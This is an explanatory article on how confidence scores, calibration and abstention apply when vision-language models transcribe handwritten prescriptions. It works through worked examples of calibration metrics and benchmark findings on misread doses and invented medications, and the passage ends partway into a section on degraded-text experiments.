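# Confidence Scores and Abstention When Vision-Language Models Read Handwritten Clinical Documents

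## What a confidence score on a transcribed prescription means

Many clinicians still write prescriptions by hand, and somebody has to copy the handwriting into a computer before software can check the dose or look for clashes with the patient's other drugs. Vision-language models, which take an image and some text as input and write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, can now do much of this copying. But their wrong readings look just like their right ones. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026), a test of four leading models on 200 prescriptions from Indian outpatient clinics, gives the example of a 50 on the page that becomes a 500 in the record.

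A confidence score is a number attached to a transcription that should rise with its chance of being correct. If the score is good, software can accept the readings that are very likely right and abstain on the rest, leaving those fields blank and passing them to a person. People misread prescriptions too, and an illegible one can lead a pharmacist to dispense the wrong drug. *A scoping review of legibility of hand-written prescriptions and drug-orders* (Ariaga, Balzan and Falzon, 2023) found 15 studies of illegible prescriptions, though most were more than ten years old.

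### From photograph to record

Suppose a prescription contains the line "warfarin 2.5 mg once daily", with a faint decimal point. If the model misses the point, it will transcribe the dose as 25 mg. Warfarin is a blood thinner, and ten times the intended dose would be dangerous.

First, a vision encoder divides the photograph into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each. A smaller network, the projector, converts these lists into visual tokens, which the language model processes alongside ordinary text. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a projector that compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into a single token. *VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that read long texts as images, reports that the same model uses patches 16 pixels wide, so each visual token covers 32 by 32 pixels and an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 784 tokens.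 If that image shows a whole page, the decimal point fills only a tiny part of one 32-by-32 square, and the language model receives information about it only after this compression.

The language model then writes the transcription token by token. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the image and the text so far. Huang, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Selective Label Smoothing for Calibrating Sequence Recognition Model*, write the probability of a whole transcription $Y$ of image $x$ as the product of these token probabilities:

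$$P(Y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This product is the probability that the model would write exactly this string, not the probability that the transcription is right. "2.5 mg" and "2.5mg" are the same dose, but the model splits its probability between them. Each factor also depends on the text already written, so a high value may come as much from the language prior (which text is likely regardless of the image) as from the handwriting.

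Next, software parses the text into fields. Somil and colleagues give each model one prescription image and a schema, a template that lists the fields to fill and their types. The model returns a record in JSON, a common format for structured data. For each medicine, the record holds the drug name as written, a corrected name where necessary, the active ingredient, frequency, duration, dosage form and relation to meals. Prescriptions usually give only a brand name, so the model has to infer the active ingredient from its knowledge of pharmacology. A confidence score on that field therefore covers errors in this inference, which can occur even when the handwriting is clear, as well as errors in reading.

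Two of the four models returned unparseable output for the largest image in all three runs, and Somil and colleagues counted every field on those records as missed. Output that parses can still score poorly. In *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of extraction from complex documents, 90% of the outputs for sports results were valid JSON but only 12.5% of the fields passed, partly because the scoring penalised structural errors in long nested lists.

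The last step is deciding whether a value enters the record. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers invoices and order forms at the Singaporean bank OCBC, describes a simple gate that accepts a field if its estimated probability of being correct is at least a threshold and otherwise sends it to a reviewer. Simple gates can still reject usable readings or accept wrong ones. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) describes a small model that read 27 handwritten captures containing 45 medications. A final exact-match check threw out 7 of the 11 drug names that the model had nearly right. A looser check raised the number of medications recovered from 3 to 7 but let one more garbled name through.

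The meaning of a confidence score depends on the rule for what counts as correct. *MedDocBench*, a bilingual benchmark of clinical forms, can score answers with or without tidying them first (mapping field names, normalising values and tolerating near-matches), and this choice moved the scores of 12 models by between 0.13 and 0.46. Jin and colleagues treat two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.005, which is half a cent on an invoice. The same rule would treat doses of 0.002 mg and 0.006 mg as equal. Their rule for text fields removes everything except letters and digits, so if a strength field were handled as text, "2.5 mg" and "25 mg" would both become "25mg". Any confidence score fitted to such labels would be trained to count the missing decimal point as correct. Somil and colleagues are stricter where it matters, marking each cell in the medicine table as pass or fail,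 with no partial credit for a near-miss.

### Ink that nobody can settle, and text that a better reader could read

The warfarin line could be in doubt for two reasons. The pen may have skipped, so that no reader could tell from the page whether a decimal point was there, or the point may be visible to a pharmacist but missed by the model. Statisticians call the first kind of doubt aleatoric and the second epistemic. Ramessur, Thomas and colleagues, in *Towards Evaluating Capabilities of Vision Language Models in Ophthalmology*, define aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible noise in the process that produced the data, and epistemic uncertainty as reducible uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, such as too little training data.

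Even trained readers cannot make out some handwriting. In *Impact of Illegible Prescriptions on Dispensing Practice*, a pilot study in South Africa, 59 pharmacy staff read five illegible prescriptions, giving 885 readings of individual items. Wrong and "unsure" answers together made up 70–84%, and most answers were "unsure". The researchers chose these prescriptions because they were illegible, so the result doesn't show how common such handwriting is. *ATHAAR* (2026), a dataset of medieval Arabic scientific manuscripts, provides a cleaner example from far outside medicine. Its annotators had a detailed guide but still disagreed about digits whose shapes fit no standard numeral family. They also disagreed about words in which the scribe had left out the dots that distinguish one letter from another, and more training would not recover those missing dots.

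*Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026) provides the best evidence here on text that a better reader could read. Participants filmed household text while walking backwards, so the median height of the same words shrank from 28 pixels to 11. Models' accuracy began to drop at around 20 pixels. Tang and Shin then further trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL on such frames. The share of words read correctly rose from 57% to 70% for the smaller model and from 61% to 70% for the larger one, and the number of inserted words fell by more than half. Since the images were the same before and after training, at least some of the uncertainty had come from the model.

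It is harder to say how much. The labels come from the sharp opening frame, and Tang and Shin point out that a later frame's label may include words no longer visible in that frame, so a model can score well by guessing. Guessing works well on food packaging, where "Calories" reliably follows "Nutrition Facts", but much worse on a drug sold in several strengths. The footage also mostly showed packaging and printed pages, and participants were told not to film prescription bottles.

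The video setup also shows that whether doubt is "irreducible" depends on what the reader has to work with. A frame shot from across the kitchen may be unreadable even though the label itself is legible, and a second photograph then resolves the doubt. If the paper itself is ambiguous, somebody has to call the prescriber. The two kinds of doubt are hard to separate in practice. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) points out that annotators may disagree because a case is truly ambiguous or merely because it is difficult, and that the same is true of corrupted images. The distinction is still worth keeping because it determines the right output.

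When nobody can read the handwriting, the model should output "illegible". Any dose it writes instead is a guess, which is unsafe to rely on even if it happens to match what the doctor meant. *Certainly Uncertain* (2024), a dataset of questions about images, treats admitting uncertainty as the appropriate response in every category of uncertainty it covers. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to single characters in artificially degraded identity cards, receipts and other documents. Its training rewards a model for transcribing clear characters and obscured ones that a person could still recognise, and for putting a space where a character is beyond recognition. In a prescription's strength field, even a space is risky because someone could read "2 5 mg" as "25 mg", so leaving the whole field blank seems safer.

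A test can credit a system for leaving an illegible field blank only if the answer key marks that field as illegible. Suppose that nobody can read 20 of the 1,000 fields in a test with certainty, and the annotators enter their best guess for each. A system that leaves all 20 blank is marked wrong on every one, while a system that guesses gets credit whenever it agrees with the annotators. The test therefore rewards guessing, and any confidence score tuned on it will favour guessing too. Dropping the 20 fields is no better, because then the test can't detect a system that makes up doses when the handwriting is illegible.

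Current labels only partly support a test of abstention. Somil and colleagues mark each field as Clear, Partial, Blur or Not Visible. A value in a Not Visible field counts as a fabrication, and a blank in a Partial or Blur field counts as a miss because a human annotator recovered the value. This is fair for text that a better reader could read, but it leaves no label for ink that is present but undecidable. Their two annotators matched on 96% of the comparisons. When they disagreed, a reviewer weighed the evidence and picked an answer, which removes some of the cases where "illegible" might have been the right label. Grading the legibility of real prescriptions is feasible at some scale, since three experts graded 661 of them from two Rawalpindi hospitals in *Assessment of Legibility and Completeness of Prescriptions at Tertiary Care Hospitals* (Saeed, Tousif and colleagues, 2022). But those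 grades apply to whole prescriptions, and a test of abstention needs a grade for each field.

### Measuring how good a score is

Suppose a system has transcribed $N$ fields. Field $i$ has a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, and $z_i$ is 1 if the transcription is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score has **calibration** if, among fields with a score of $c$, a share $c$ are right:

$$P(z = 1 \mid s = c) = c$$

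**Discrimination** is how well the scores rank right readings above wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right reading scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

To see how these come apart, take 200 strength fields with only two distinct scores.

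| Score | Fields | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 150 | 132 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.0525 |
| 0.70 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.0000 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the fields into $M$ bins by score, takes the gap between accuracy and average score in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps weighted by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

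Here it is 0.0525, and all of it comes from the high-scoring group. A score of 0.95 on 150 fields promises about 7 or 8 errors, and there are 18. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between score and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - z_i)^2$$

In the example it comes to 0.135.

The next two quantities describe what happens when the system uses the score. With a threshold $\tau$, the system returns a value when $s_i \ge \tau$ and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of fields for which it returns a value, and selective risk is the error rate among those fields:

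$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \tau] \qquad\quad \text{selective risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \tau]\,(1 - z_i)}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \tau]}$$

If the system accepts everything, 33 of the 200 strengths are wrong, an error rate of 16.5%. At a threshold of 0.9, it accepts the 150 high-scoring fields, so coverage is 75%. Of these, 18 are wrong, a selective risk of 12%. The other 50 fields go to the reviewer, who finds 15 wrong and 35 correct. More than half of the errors (18 of 33) are therefore in the accepted fields, which nobody reviews. The 12% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 150 fields, and its 95% interval runs from about 8% to 18%.

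The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold is lowered. This example gives only two points, 12% risk at 75% coverage and 16.5% risk at full coverage. A real score takes many values and gives a fuller curve. The area under that curve (AURC, where lower is better) summarizes how well the score separates fields to accept from fields to review. Handwriting that nobody can read with certainty limits how many fields a system can safely accept. If 5% of fields contain such handwriting, even a perfect score allows at most 95% coverage at zero risk.

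Relabelling every 0.95 as 0.88 fixes the calibration and brings ECE down to zero. The ranking hasn't changed, so AUROC stays at 0.62, which is poor, and the same 18 errors are still mixed in with the same 132 correct readings. But the score now matches the accuracy of those fields, and a threshold of 0.9 would send all 200 fields to a person. If every field instead gets the same score of 0.835, the overall accuracy, ECE is still zero, but the score is useless for deciding which fields to check. The Brier score differs only slightly between the two cases, at 0.132 for the relabelled scores and 0.138 for the constant one.

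The same thing happens with real documents. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, trained a classifier to predict whether a language model had extracted each field of an invoice correctly. On 267 test fields, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.928 and an ECE of 0.199, so it ranked the fields well, but its scores were not reliable as probabilities. Recalibration reduced the ECE to 0.034 and left the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.926. The ECE was calculated with ten bins, which averaged fewer than 30 fields each, so the exact values are somewhat imprecise, but a change of that size is unlikely to be noise.

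A low ECE can also hide calibration errors that cancel out. Suppose 100 durations and 100 doses all have a score of 0.9, and all of the durations are right but only 80 of the doses are. Overall accuracy is 90%, so the gap between score and accuracy is zero, but the doses are wrong twice as often as their score implies. Jin and colleagues therefore set their error control separately for each type of field, and a dosing field needs the same treatment.

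### Token, field or whole prescription

A model assigns probabilities to tokens, a reviewer checks fields, and the patient's treatment depends on the whole prescription. A confidence score that is well calibrated at one of these levels can be misleading at the next.

A field's confidence score combines the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a strength takes four tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.50, 0.99 and 0.99, the second being a doubtful digit. The product is 0.49 and the minimum is 0.50. The geometric mean, which adjusts for length, is 0.83, so the reading looks fairly safe even though the model gave one digit a probability of only 0.50. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (2026) argues for the geometric mean because it keeps texts of different lengths comparable. In its experiments on text questions, taking the minimum pushed ECE as high as 0.567 for models that write from left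 to right, against 0.19–0.21 under the other definitions. But those answers can be long, and one unlikely word in a long explanation often does no harm. The case for averaging is much weaker for a strength, which has only a few characters and is ruined if one is wrong. Whichever method is used, the combined score needs to be checked against field accuracy before anyone treats it as a probability.

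A single confidence score for a whole transcription can suggest that something is wrong but doesn't show where, according to *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025), which looks for errors in transcriptions by GPT models. A pharmacist given a low score for a 12-line medication list would have to reread all of it.

Speech recognition has the same problem. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, evaluated one model's raw probabilities for single words and whole utterances. On clean audiobook recordings, the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of ranking, was 99.29% for words and 77.63% for utterances. Much of the drop comes from how often the model was right, because a random score gets an area roughly equal to the share of correct items, which was about 97% for words and 69% for utterances. The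 word-level figure is therefore less impressive than it looks, and both levels had plenty of room for improvement.

From fields to a whole prescription, the arithmetic is unforgiving. If five fields each have a 0.99 chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is

$$0.99^5 \approx 0.951$$

or about 95%. With three medicines of five fields each it is $0.99^{15}$, or 86%. Errors are probably not independent, since the same hurried handwriting runs through the whole page. Clustering helps the total, because more of the errors fall on prescriptions that were already wrong. For five fields at 0.99, the chance of a fully correct prescription lies somewhere between 95% and 99%, however the errors are related.

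*VAREX* (Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues, 2026) reports both field and form accuracy on 1,777 typed US government forms with a median of 11 fields. The best model tested got 98.0% of fields exactly right but only 82.8% of forms. If errors were independent, it would get about 80% of 11-field forms entirely right. GPT-4o got 94.8% of fields and 64.3% of forms, compared with 56% if errors were independent. Both models may have exceeded these predictions because errors cluster on the same forms, but variation in form length would also have this effect. Some forms were marked wrong because of mistakes in the answer key. The medicine table of a handwritten prescription is much harder to read than these clean printed pages.

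Field scores can't reveal that the model skipped a line. The record then contains no field for that medicine, so no score can fall below the threshold. Every field that is present may warrant its score of 0.99 while the patient's warfarin is missing. Detecting the omission requires a check on the whole prescription, such as comparing the number of medicines in the record with the number of lines on the page.

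## Transcription tests on handwritten medication documents

Several research groups have tested vision-language models on handwritten prescriptions and medication lists. They recorded whether each reading was right but not how confident the model was, so their results don't show whether a confidence threshold could catch the errors. For example, a model that gets 35 of 100 doses wrong has a 35% error rate whether or not it is less confident about the wrong ones. If its confidence is low on those 35 and high on the other 65, a threshold could send every error to a person and still accept the 65 correct doses. No threshold would help if its confidence is about the same on all 100.

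### Why one accuracy figure isn't enough

Many tests report a single character error rate (CER), which is the number of edits needed to turn the transcription into the true text, divided by the length of the true text. *A hybrid deep learning–based OCR model for handwritten medical prescriptions* (Ameer, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) reports a CER of 3.4% for GPT-4o on 508 images from the web and phone cameras. Only 175 were handwritten, and the rest included printed labels and packaging. But even a CER for handwriting alone would be a poor measure of whether doses were read correctly. On a prescription of 400 characters, writing 500 mg for 50 mg gives a CER of 0.25%, while getting three letters of the clinic's street name wrong gives 0.75%.

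Scoring by field instead of by character helps, but it can still miss an invented drug. For example, a page might list four medicines with four fields each. Model A reads 15 of the 16 fields correctly but writes 500 mg for 50 mg in the other. Model B reads all 16 correctly but adds a fifth medicine that isn't on the page. If accuracy is the share of the page's fields that a model reads correctly, A scores 94% and B scores 100%.

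A confidence score on the dose might catch A's error, but B's error needs the same line count that would reveal a skipped medicine.

### The four measures in RxScribe Bench

Somil and colleagues designed RxScribe Bench around this problem. They assign every part of the record to one of three tiers: medication, clinical (such as diagnoses, allergies and recommended tests) or non-clinical (prescriber, clinic and date). They report four separate measures, which they call axes.

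Correctness gives credit for right values. It is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ (credit divided by the number of fields the model filled in) and recall $R$ (credit divided by the number of fields with a value on the page):

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Model A from the example has $P = R = 0.94$, so $F = 0.94$. Model B filled in 20 fields and got 16 right, so $P = 0.80$, $R = 1$ and $F = 0.89$. The formula penalises the invented medicine, but a model that invented nothing and misread 11% of the fields would also get 0.89, so correctness alone can't show whether a model invented a medicine.

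The hallucination measure counts fabrications by severity. The most serious are invented medicines and wrong active ingredients for real medicines, followed by invented clinical values, such as a lab test nobody ordered, and then invented administrative details. A misread dose doesn't count as a fabrication and only lowers correctness.

Engagement and robustness both depend on the legibility labels. Somil and colleagues use "hard" for fields labeled Partial or Blur, which a person could still read. Engagement measures how often the model attempts hard and clear fields, and how often it leaves a field blank when that field is empty on the page. Robustness measures how much credit the model gets on hard fields and how far that falls below its credit on clear ones.

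Each model read each of the 200 prescriptions three times, for a total of 600 runs per model. The runs were independent ("cold"), with no retry after a failure.

| | GPT-5.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Muse Spark 1.2 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, whole record | 68.1% | 67.0% | 64.5% | 61.7% |
| Correctness, medicine table | 57.8% | 55.1% | 49.5% | 47.1% |
| Correctness, everything else | 77.8% | 78.9% | 78.9% | 75.6% |
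| Medication fabrications per run | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Hard fields attempted | 77.8% | 80.6% | 75.8% | 80.1% |
| Absent fields left blank | 92.6% | 82.9% | 91.3% | 79.4% |
| Credit on hard fields (blanks score zero) | 49.2% | 51.0% | 48.1% | 46.4% |
| Credit on clear fields (blanks score zero) | 69.5% | 69.5% | 64.0% | 65.2% |

GPT-5.6 was the most accurate model on the medicine table but also fabricated the most medication entries. The old single hallucination rate, which Somil and colleagues still publish for comparison, hides this by combining medication fabrications with other errors. That rate is 8.9% for GPT-5.6 and 14.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's rate is much higher, although it fabricated fewer medication entries, because it filled in many more blank fields elsewhere.

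The medicine table scored 20 to 29 points below the rest of the record. Somil and colleagues think the scoring method explains at least as much of this gap as reading accuracy does, because near-misses earn partial credit only outside the medicine table.

The published figures also don't allow the comparison that motivates the benchmark, between invented drugs and misread doses, because they give a rate for neither. Most of the medication fabrications were wrong active ingredients, but the counts combine these with wholly invented medicines. The medicine table has no column for strength, so misread doses aren't counted there.

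Somil and colleagues report the standard deviation of scores over all 600 runs, which is about 14 to 16 points for each model. Much of that spread presumably comes from some prescriptions being harder than others, so it doesn't show how much the readings of a single prescription vary. They don't report how often a model gives the same wrong answer every time, which the repeated runs could have shown.

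### Dosing instructions fail more often than drug names

Jacobs, Beca and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of handwriting recognition by large language models (LLMs)*, break down errors by type of dosing instruction. At a Dutch hospital, 33 pharmacists and pharmacy technicians each copied out one of two lists of ten medicines in their everyday handwriting. Three GPT models then transcribed photographs of the lists. Each medicine earned up to four points, for name, dose, frequency and route, so a perfect list scored 40.

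GPT-4.1 had a median score of 38.5, GPT-4o 38 and GPT-4o mini 34. GPT-4.1 rarely mistook one drug for another, and no drug suffered this on more than two lists. A median of 38.5 out of 40 sounds nearly good enough to use, but the errors were concentrated in certain dosing instructions:

| Type of entry | Dose and frequency misread by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| No added complexity | 3% |
| No strength or dose given | 14% |
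| Specific times of day | 27% |
| "As needed" | 35% |

The exact percentages are uncertain because there were at most 20 medicines, so each type of instruction came from only a few of them, copied out by 16 or 17 people. Some of the errors may also have little to do with handwriting. "One tablet as needed, at most three a day" has no single frequency, so a model can read every word correctly and still fill in the frequency field incorrectly. But a gap between 3% and 35% is too big to ignore, and a system that gives all dosing fields the same confidence would be badly calibrated on both types of instruction.

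Ten people also rated the legibility of each list from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between their average rating and GPT-4.1's score was 0.655, and the correlations for the other two models were similar. The models therefore tend to score lower on lists that people find harder to read, which suggests that image quality could feed into a confidence score. But the correlation accounts for only about 43% of the variation in rank, and a rating for a whole list can't identify a single hard-to-read line, such as the "as needed" line, on an otherwise neat page. The writers were pharmacy staff copying from a list, so their writing was probably neater than a busy doctor's.

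Empty fields can also make average accuracy misleading. In *From Handwriting to Structured Data*, Pather, Fouché and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 49 real maternity records from South Africa, which mix tick-boxes, dates, measurements and free text. Many fields are empty, and a model gets credit for leaving them empty. GPT-5.4's median accuracy on dates and numbers was 89% with empty fields included and 39% without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 88% and 67%. A confidence of 0.89 might therefore suit GPT-5.4's date and number fields overall but be far too high for those that were filled in. These records are clinical forms, not prescriptions, but a prescription template with optional fields for route or duration could lead to the same mistake.

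In an older test by Amazon researchers, the model recovered medicine names much more often than strengths. In *RxLens*, Jagatap, Merugu and Comar (2025) gave Claude 3 Sonnet 1,469 handwritten prescriptions, along with machine-read text and likely matches from a pharmacy catalogue. The model recovered the name of 57% of the medicines, the name and dosage form of 41%, and the name, form and strength of only 18%. Strength was also often missed on 1,001 printed prescriptions, where the figures were 82%, 73% and 31%. Among medicines with the right name and form, the model got the strength about as often in handwriting (44%) as in print (42%). One possible reason for the low strength scores is that the answer key came from pharmacists' orders, and the strength of the product ordered may not always appear on the page. A language model also marked the answers, and it was stricter than human markers.

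In *MIRAGE*, Mankash, Kota and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o on simulated prescriptions written by Indian doctors. It scored 7.6%, where a medicine counted as correct only if both its name and dosage were right. Smaller models trained on about half a million such records reached about 80 to 82%, but they did worse on rarer drugs. In *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (late 2026), a system built on a model small enough to run on a phone could find 41 of 45 handwritten medications, but the system's own gate reduced that to 20.

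Today's strongest models read archival documents much better than GPT-4o did. RISE, a group at the University of Basel, runs a benchmark of humanities documents, and Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 score between 97 and 98 on its twentieth-century index cards, which mix handwriting, typing and print. *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* reports that Gemini 3 Pro got 1.3% of words wrong in English records from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Yet its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55% on the RxScribe medicine table. Strict marking and the inferred active ingredients explain part of the low score, but success with archives may not carry over to prescriptions. There seems to be no published test of the newest Claude models on prescriptions.

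### How ciprofloxacin became gliclazide

In the Dutch study, GPT-4.1 transcribed ciprofloxacin 500 mg, an antibiotic, as gliclazide 30 mg, a diabetes drug. Jacobs and colleagues interpret this as the model misreading 500 mg as 30 mg and then, because ciprofloxacin doesn't come in that strength, replacing it with a drug that does. The model could also have misread the name first and then picked a strength to match, but in both explanations one error leads to the other.

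A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the ink makes "ciprofloxacin" ten times as likely as "gliclazide", but bad handwriting makes "30" twenty times as likely as "500". Suppose also that ciprofloxacin 500 mg and gliclazide 30 mg are equally common, and that ciprofloxacin 30 mg and gliclazide 500 mg are a thousand times rarer. Multiplying the weights for each possible record gives its score, and dividing that score by the sum of all four scores gives its probability.

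| Record | Name fits ink | Strength fits ink | How common | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciprofloxacin 500 mg | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 33% |
| Ciprofloxacin 30 mg | 10 | 20 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.7% |
| Gliclazide 30 mg | 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 66% |
| Gliclazide 500 mg | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | under 0.01% |

The most likely record is gliclazide 30 mg, even though the handwriting clearly looks more like the correct drug name, ciprofloxacin. A model that read the two fields separately would have written "ciprofloxacin 30 mg". That is also wrong, but a pharmacist would notice it at once, as would software that checks strengths against a drug list. Gliclazide does come in 30 mg tablets, so the wrong record passes the same check, and its consistency hides the misreading.

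The confidence scores would also be misleading. Once the model has written "gliclazide", the probability of "30 mg" is above 99.9%, because hardly any other strength fits. A threshold of 0.99 on the strength field would accept it. Only the 66% on the drug name indicates a possible error, so a system that leaves just the name blank would keep the wrong dose. When the name is in doubt, a person should check the strength as well.

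This also invalidates the usual calculation for combining fields, which assumes that their errors are independent. In the example, the name is wrong with probability 66% and the strength with probability 67%. Under that assumption, both would be wrong 44% of the time, but the true figure is 66%.

A language prior about what doctors usually prescribe helps a model read common drug names, but it can also push the model towards the wrong drug, especially when the right one is unusual. Mankash and colleagues gave one of their models the patient's age and sex and the doctor's 15 most frequently prescribed drugs. Accuracy fell, and they suspect that the model relied too heavily on the list.

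### Blanks are a poor sign of doubt

These tests have no confidence scores, so the closest thing to abstention is a field the model leaves blank. Pather and colleagues observed that when models couldn't interpret a field, they returned a blank, the nearest plausible value or an invented one, and didn't flag any of these as uncertain. The nine models filled in 6% to 23% of the fields that were empty on the real forms.

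On RxScribe, the four models left 19–24% of hard fields blank and 11–14% of clear ones, so they abstained somewhat more often on difficult handwriting. But there were 19,665 clear fields and only 1,740 hard ones. Where the page had a value, GPT-5.6 left 2,227 clear fields and 386 hard fields blank, so 85% of these blanks fell on clear handwriting. For the other models the share was 86–87%. Most of these blanks are omissions of legible text, and a reviewer who treated each one as a sign of illegible handwriting would usually be wrong.

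The models also left too few of the hard fields blank for their remaining answers to be safe. They earned 58–63% of the available credit on the hard fields they answered, compared with 73–79% on the clear fields they answered. A useful confidence score would have to be lower on those hard fields, but we can't tell from the blanks alone whether the models' internal probabilities were lower there.

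An explicit instruction to abstain might change this behaviour, but it would also lower the models' scores, since Somil and colleagues count blanks on hard fields as misses. In a dosing field, a blank that prompts a phone call is much better than a wrong number, yet both score zero on correctness.

### How people do on the same kind of document

In *Illegible handwriting and other prescription errors on prescriptions at National District Hospital* (2017), Brits, Botha and colleagues asked five doctors, five nurses and five pharmacists to read 20 real prescriptions from a hospital in Bloemfontein, South Africa. A senior physician confirmed the right answers with the prescribers. The median share of correct readings was 88% for doctors, 82% for nurses and 75% for pharmacists. The pharmacists may have done worst because they were inexperienced, since most were in their compulsory year of community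 service. Nobody ran a model on these prescriptions, and the scoring differs from RxScribe's, so we can't tell from these results whether people or models read better.

People make the same kinds of dangerous errors. Three of the 15 readers read a 4 mg injection of the sedative lorazepam as 40 mg, which Brits and colleagues describe as a lethal dose. Ten of the 15 read 750 mg of the antibiotic cefuroxime as 250 mg, so a majority vote would have returned the wrong dose. Abbreviations accounted for 60% of the errors in drug names, while the readers made only one mistake on a generic name written out in full.

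Unlike the readers above, who had to answer, the 59 pharmacy staff and students in *Impact of Illegible Prescriptions on Dispensing Practice* could choose "unsure", so their results are a rare measurement of human abstention. On the dose, they were right 32% of the time, wrong 23% and unsure 45%. They therefore answered 55% of the time (their coverage), and 42% of those answers were wrong (their selective risk). They were less cautious about the quantity to dispense, where they answered 71% of the time and 58% of those answers were wrong. On drug names they were unsure 62% of the time. Perhaps people guess more readily at numbers because any digit gives a possible quantity, while a half-read name usually isn't a drug.

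About two-thirds of these participants were students or interns, and the prescriptions were deliberately illegible, so experienced pharmacists reading ordinary prescriptions would surely do better. But abstention is only useful if the person who receives the blank field can resolve it. In the same survey, 80% said they contact the prescriber when a medicine or dose is ambiguous, but 32% said they hesitate to call, some because they didn't want to seem incompetent and others because prescribers were hard to reach or rude.

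## Experiments with blurred, hidden and altered text

When a model gets a dose right, it may have read the handwriting or made a lucky guess. Researchers can tell these apart by damaging or altering the text themselves. Because they know exactly what is still visible, anything in the output that the image doesn't support must have come from the model. Hardly any of these experiments use handwriting, and they score readings without recording confidence. But they do test whether the output changes when the evidence disappears, which every confidence score depends on.

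### How the language prior fills a gap

The language prior that may have turned ciprofloxacin into gliclazide can also mislead a model within a single field. The calculation in that example, which multiplied how well each record fits the ink by how common it is, is a case of Bayes' rule. For a possible reading $y$ of an image $x$:

$$P(y \mid x, \text{context}) \propto P(x \mid y)\,P(y \mid \text{context})$$

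The second factor is the language prior. Models don't compute the two factors separately, but the rule approximates well what happens as the ink fades. Suppose a doctor prescribes metformin, a diabetes drug, at 850 mg, and that 90% of metformin prescriptions are for 500 mg and the other 10% are for 850 mg.

| State of the ink | How much better it fits 850 than 500 | Probability of 850 | Probability of 500 | Output |
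|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1,000 times | 99% | 1% | 850 mg |
| Slightly blurred | 20 times | 69% | 31% | 850 mg |
| Badly blurred | 2 times | 18% | 82% | 500 mg |
| Nothing visible | Equally well | 10% | 90% | 500 mg |

The output looks like an ordinary dose in every row. Confidence drops from 99% to 69% and then rises to 90%, because the model can rely only on its prior once the ink is gone. A threshold of 80% would reject the correct reading of the slightly blurred dose and accept both wrong readings.

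The 90% confidence could be well calibrated even if the model can't read the dose. If nine in ten illegible metformin doses are 500 mg, guessing 500 mg every time is right 90% of the time but wrong for every patient on 850 mg. Good calibration therefore doesn't guarantee that the model read the dose from the page, so a system also needs a way to tell whether the field is legible.

In principle the model could write "illegible" like any other string of tokens, but it rarely does. He and colleagues suggest this is because training data contains few damaged documents with labels for what is unreadable, and because the later stages of training usually assume clear images.

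Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tested how much a model relies on a language prior by varying how much visual detail it gets. DeepSeek-OCR, a model built for reading documents, has several settings that use more or fewer visual tokens per page. On ordinary English pages, its precision was 88% at the lowest of three settings and 98% at the highest. On pages of random letter strings, where a language prior can't help, it was 20% and 62%. Without the prior's help, precision was therefore 68 points lower at the lowest setting and 36 points lower at the highest. PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional text recogniser, scored 90% on the random strings, only 5 points below its score on ordinary text, which suggests that random letters are not much harder to recognise in themselves.

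### Teaching a model to leave gaps

KIE-HVQA, a test set built by He and colleagues (June 2025), has 400 items, each pairing a damaged document image with a question about its text. The images come from two existing collections, one of them of receipts, and from identity cards and similar documents with fictional details. In the example word "Beautiful", the "e" is partly hidden and the "t" and "i" are unreadable, so the correct transcription keeps the "e" and leaves spaces for the other two.

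The score for a transcription $p$ against the target $t$ is based on $d$, the same count of edits that the CER uses:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d(p,t)}{\max(|p|,|t|)}$$

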